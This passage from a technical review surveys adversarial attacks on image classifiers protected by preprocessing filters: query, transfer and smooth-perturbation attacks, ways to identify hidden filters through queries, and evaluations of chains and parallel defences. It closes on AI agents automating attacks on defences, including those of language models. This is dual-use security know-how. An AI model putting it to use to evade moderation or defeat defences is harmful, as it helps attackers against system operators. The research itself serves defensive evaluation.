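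The column for all copies matters when attackers can resubmit an image. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing with a single purification understates this risk. If DiffPure used one copy each time, an attacker who could submit the same image ten times would succeed on about 83% of images. Voting makes the answer more stable, so resubmission helps the attacker less, and this benefit is clearer than any improvement against a single attempt.

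Voting takes a lot of computing time, though. On a high-end A100 graphics processor, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.29 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 picture, 6.54 seconds for ten copies and 26.53 seconds for 128.

### Smooth changes that survive noise and denoising

Most attacks change each pixel separately, which creates fine, irregular patterns that noise can cover up. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It gives every pixel its own small averaging filter and adjusts the filters' weights along with direct changes to the picture. It also keeps the result below a limit on LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person.

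This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to at most 3.13%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. On ImageNet, with eight copies, no purified system scored above 0.39%. Adversarial training did not help, as DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network scored 0.78%. These figures are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack does not limit how far a single colour value can change. But they do show that voting over random copies offers little protection against changes that most of the copies preserve.

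*TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on DiffPure and a one-step denoiser, and both scored 0.0%. Its own purifier, which adjusts each picture by optimisation, did much better, but the test used only 64 pictures.

The attack would also be a useful test of noise and bilateral filtering. A bilateral filter smooths away fine texture but largely preserves gradual changes in colour. An attacker can spread such a change over so many pixels that independent noise does little to hide it.

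## Does combining help against attackers who cannot see the model?

In most of the tests so far, the attacker had a copy of the network, but someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's moderation system usually doesn't. They can upload pictures and see how the system responds, or prepare a picture on their own computer and hope it works. Filters hinder both approaches, sometimes a great deal, but much less once the attacker works out what the filters do.

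### Queries and substitutes

A query attack sends the system many slightly different pictures and learns from its answers. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced a version that needs only the final label. It starts with a heavily altered picture that the system already mislabels, then reduces the change while keeping the label wrong. Later versions also estimate a gradient. From a picture x near the decision boundary, they try B random changes u₁ to u_B, scaled by a small number α, and compute

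(1/B) Σ φ(x + αu_b) u_b,

where φ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Directions that tend to produce a wrong label add up, and the others cancel out. If a chain of filters erases these small changes, the labels do not vary and the attacker learns nothing from them.

Mahmood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transfer attack by how the attacker trains the substitute network. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker trains it on ordinary labelled pictures and never queries the defended system. In an adaptive one, the attacker sends training pictures to the system and trains the substitute on the labels it returns, so the substitute learns to imitate the filters and the classifier together. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the share of adversarial images that transfer can range from a few per cent to almost 100%. If parallel branches must agree,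 an adversarial image has to transfer to all of them.

### How filters waste queries

In *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin and colleagues ran query attacks on an ImageNet classifier whose input images first went through ordinary processing steps, most of which were not meant as defences. The table gives the average L2 distortion that one attack needed to produce any wrong label.

| Step before the classifier | Attack that ignores the step | Attack that accounts for it |
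|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels wide | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels wide, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| The same shrinking, averaging neighbouring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network, eight versions | 24.0 to 32.7 | 6.6 to 15.8 |

Shrinking with averaging made the unaware attack about seven times less effective. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, an increase from 3.7 to 28.5. Sending more queries did not make up the difference, since the progress of unaware attacks levelled off after about 10,000 queries.

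The simpler kind of shrinking keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who knows which pixels remain changes only those, but the unaware attacker changes every pixel, and so needs 1,024/224 ≈ 4.6 times the L2 distortion to have the same effect on the ones that remain. This explains the 16.5 in the table, which is almost exactly 3.6 × 4.6.

The L2 figures for shrinking make the increase in the attack's visibility look larger than it is. A distortion of 16.5 spread over the large picture changes each colour value by about 2.4 brightness steps, the same as a distortion of 3.6 over the small one. A distortion of 25.5 over the large picture changes each value by 3.7 steps. Rounding and JPEG compression leave the picture's size unchanged, so against those filters the unaware attacker did have to change each value more than twice as much.

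Attackers who accounted for rounding or JPEG compression could fool the system with less distortion than the bare classifier required. Rounding may help them by enlarging small changes that cross a cutoff. Shrinking the image can also introduce a new weakness. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a query attack on the shrinking step and the classifier together. The attack defeated most defences designed to protect that step.

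Sitawarin and colleagues write that their attacks do as well against the whole system as against the model alone, which holds for cropping and the simplest shrinking but not for every row of the table. Against neural compression, aware attackers still needed roughly two to four times the distortion they needed against the model alone. Averaging also increases the distortion an attacker needs, because raising the average of four pixels by some amount means raising all four by that amount, which doubles the L2 distortion.

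They also tested chains, using an attack that aims for a chosen label. Against the bare classifier, this attack needed a distortion of 19.1.

| Filters | Unaware attack | Aware attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, keeping single pixels | 90.5 | 19.4 | 79% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 52.7 | 21.0 | 60% |
| Shrinking, cropping, 8-bit rounding | 122.4 | 97.9 | 20% |
| Shrinking, cropping, JPEG compression | 283.1 | 153.7 | 46% |
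| Shrinking by a smaller factor, 6-bit rounding | 89.8 | 49.0 | 45% |

Knowing the filters helped the attacker much less against chains, but this is probably weaker evidence for combining them than it seems. The chain of 8-bit rounding, shrinking and cropping should have been almost as easy to beat as shrinking alone, because 8-bit rounding does no more than saving an ordinary image file does, and an attacker can easily get around shrinking and cropping. The 97.9 is therefore probably due more to the attack, which treated the whole chain as one filter, than to the chain.

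### Working out the filters from outside

To account for the filters, an attacker first has to find out what they are. Sitawarin and colleagues did this by guessing and checking. They found two almost identical pictures that the model labelled differently, so that nearly any disturbance would change one of the labels. They then altered both pictures in ways that a suspected filter would erase. Both labels stayed the same if the guess was right, but at least one usually changed if it was wrong.

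On publicly hosted models, identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a JPEG quality setting took 70. Identifying how a system resized its images took 632 queries, or about 49 if the attacker considered only common sizes. An attacker can identify the filters in a chain one after another. They only have to do this once per system, and it takes far fewer queries than the thousands needed for each adversarial image.

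The method can expose a deliberate defence only if the attacker's guesses include the right filter, and they may not include an unusual combination. It also relies on the model giving the same picture the same label every time, which a random filter prevents.

### Noise and alarms

Random noise hinders query attacks more than most filters do. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which small amounts of noise impeded all the query attacks of the time, and Mahmood and colleagues left query attacks out of their tests for this reason. These attacks work close to the decision boundary, where the noise often decides the label. Suppose a picture on one side of the boundary gets the wrong label 55% of the time and one on the other side 45% of the time. The attacker would need to repeat a query about 270 times to tell which side a picture is on with 95% accuracy.

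White-box tests don't show this benefit, because an attacker who has the network can average gradients instead of labels. The benefit comes from the noise, so it justifies including noise in a combination but not adding other filters.

Parallel branches can also help if the system flags images on which they disagree. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* argues that the total number of queries is a poor measure of how hard an attack is to carry out. A service may slow down or suspend an account that keeps sending images it flags, and existing attacks send many of them. A disagreement check that flagged most of an attacker's images could stop the attack early, although its false alarms would also affect ordinary users.

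### Transfer attacks on a chain and on branches

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences against transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured how much each defence improved accuracy on attacked pictures compared with an undefended system. Against an adaptive attacker with all the training data, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points on each dataset.

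On CIFAR-10, BaRT, the long random chain, gained at least 12 points against the attacker with all the training data. But against attackers with less data, chains of one, four or seven transformations did about as well as no defence, and a chain of ten usually did worse. The chain of ten also labelled about 48% of unattacked pictures correctly, compared with 92.8% for the undefended network.

On Fashion-MNIST, a chain of six transformations raised accuracy against transferred attacks by more than 25 points but lowered clean accuracy by 15. A chain of eight lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points and protected no better than chains of four or six.

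The best results came from BUZz, a parallel defence. Each branch has its own network and its own fixed, secret transformation, and the system rejects the image unless all branches agree. With eight branches, it gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 80.9 on Fashion-MNIST against one of the strongest attacks. Clean accuracy fell by 17.1 and 15.8 points respectively.

These are large gains, and they fit the argument that an image rarely transfers to many different branches at once. But three of the paper's four researchers had also designed BUZz, and their attack was limited. It used one small network as a substitute for all eight branches and discarded every training picture that BUZz rejected, because the substitute had no label for rejection. The researchers leave open whether an attacker could gain by using those pictures. They also count rejected images as failed attacks, which is only appropriate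 if the system can safely refuse a picture.

Simpler defences did little. A modified form of JPEG compression, the study's only single-filter defence of this kind, gained 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 against the attacker with all the data, but otherwise performed about the same as no defence or worse. Another defence resized and padded many copies of the picture at random, then used a second classifier to interpret the spread of outputs. It was not significantly better than no defence. Its main network was unchanged, so images designed on a similar network probably still fooled it. BaRT and BUZz distort pictures so much that their networks need retraining, which makes those networks harder to imitate but less accurate.

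### A median filter in the 2017 competition

The 2017 competition tested transfer, since attackers could neither see nor query the defences. Attackers could change each colour value by 4 to 16 steps. Yerkebulan Berdibekov entered a system that applied a 2 × 2 median filter and then averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. It labelled 91.2% of the attacked pictures correctly and came fourth out of 107 entries. The organisers' best baseline, a single adversarially trained network without a filter, scored 77.3%. Against the attack that worked best on each, Berdibekov's system scored 29.2% and the baseline scored 1.9%.

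Berdibekov's own experiments, described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, suggest why the filter helped. The table gives the error rates of four adversarially trained networks whose predictions he averaged.

| Networks used to design the attack | Errors without filter | Errors with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary networks | 28.75% | 35.00% |
| The same four adversarially trained networks | 100.00% | 39.38% |
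| Nine networks, including those four | 99.38% | 43.13% |

The filter helped greatly against images designed on the networks it was defending, but it did not help against images designed on other networks and may have done slight harm. The four adversarially trained networks were public, and the winning attack used several of them, so the filter probably succeeded in the competition because it made the defended system different from the copies that attackers had. This is useful when a developer builds on a public network, but it depends on attackers not expecting the filter.

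Some attackers adapted during the competition. Berdibekov reports that new attacks with smoother changes fooled defences like his 50% to 60% of the time. The second-placed entry randomly resized and padded each picture before passing it to an adversarially trained network, and averaged the results of 30 draws. It scored 92.4% overall but 25.2% against the attack that worked best against it.

### Preparing for several possible filters

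Even one filter can greatly hinder an attacker who does not expect it. In *MissClick* (2026), an attack on models that decide where to click on a screen succeeded about 75% of the time against one model. JPEG compression or a slight blur alone cut this to below 21%. The paper warns that this result does not apply to an attacker who accounts for the filter. Attackers who do not know which filter is used can still prepare for several.

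Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, using 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The "attacker" here may be someone protecting their privacy by altering a photograph so that a recognition system cannot match it. A face recognition system first finds the face, crops the picture around it and resizes the crop. In these experiments, the attacker knew the recognition network but not which of seven face detectors did the cropping.

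When the attacker used the same detector as the system, nearly every attack succeeded. With a different detector, the success rate fell by as much as 78 percentage points, to 22%. The drop depended heavily on the pair of detectors. Images designed for one detector still succeeded 99% of the time when the system used another that cropped faces almost identically. The resizing method made hardly any difference. A second step unknown to the attacker therefore adds little protection if the attacker's changes survive it.

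Croft and colleagues then averaged the attack's loss over nine preprocessing options at each step, five with different face detectors and four with random resizing. This is the same idea as EOT. In the hardest case, averaging raised the three attacks' success rates from 66%, 69% and 84% to 90%, 89% and 90%. When the attacker had already guessed the detector correctly, averaging weakened the changes but not enough to reduce the success rate.

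The attackers drew their five detectors from the seven that the researchers used for testing, so the system's real detector was often among the five. The result shows that hiding which of a few common steps a system uses gives little protection, but not how well averaging would work against a filter that the attacker had never considered, or if the recognition network were also unknown.

### The attacker's labour

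The re-evaluations of SHIELD and BaRT required skilled researchers to write new code, but an attacker does that work once per system and can share the result, while the operator must run the extra filters and branches on every picture. This weakens the argument, which developers sometimes make, that a combination is worthwhile even if experts can break it, because most attackers will not do the work.

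The lack of a published attack is also only weak evidence that a defence is hard to break. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers seldom regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many defences at once. Experts may never have tried to break a given combination.

Their benchmark measures how much of this work AI agents can do alone. It contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. An agent succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent succeeded on 11 of the 51 research implementations, or about 21%. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

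Complicated filters did slow these agents down. The best agent failed to convert 20 of the 51 implementations into a usable form, most often because they processed the input in elaborate ways. It failed to obtain a gradient for another nine, almost always because of a step without a simple smooth version. This supports the claim about labour, at least for early 2025. Some of the difficulty was unrelated to the defences, though, since no agent succeeded on any of the 16 implementations written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow.

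A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and a group of agents broke 37%. The group broke 87% of the simplified versions, which suggests that untidy code was a larger obstacle than the defences. More capable models have since appeared, so these percentages probably understate what agents can do now.

Two recent papers suggest the same, though they study language models instead of image filters. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help started from existing attack code and outperformed more than 30 published methods. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences with automated adaptive attacks. All five had stopped nearly all static attacks, but only one withstood the adaptive ones. The labour needed to attack combined filters is therefore becoming a weaker reason to combine them, though developers can use the same automation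 to test a combination before relying on it.
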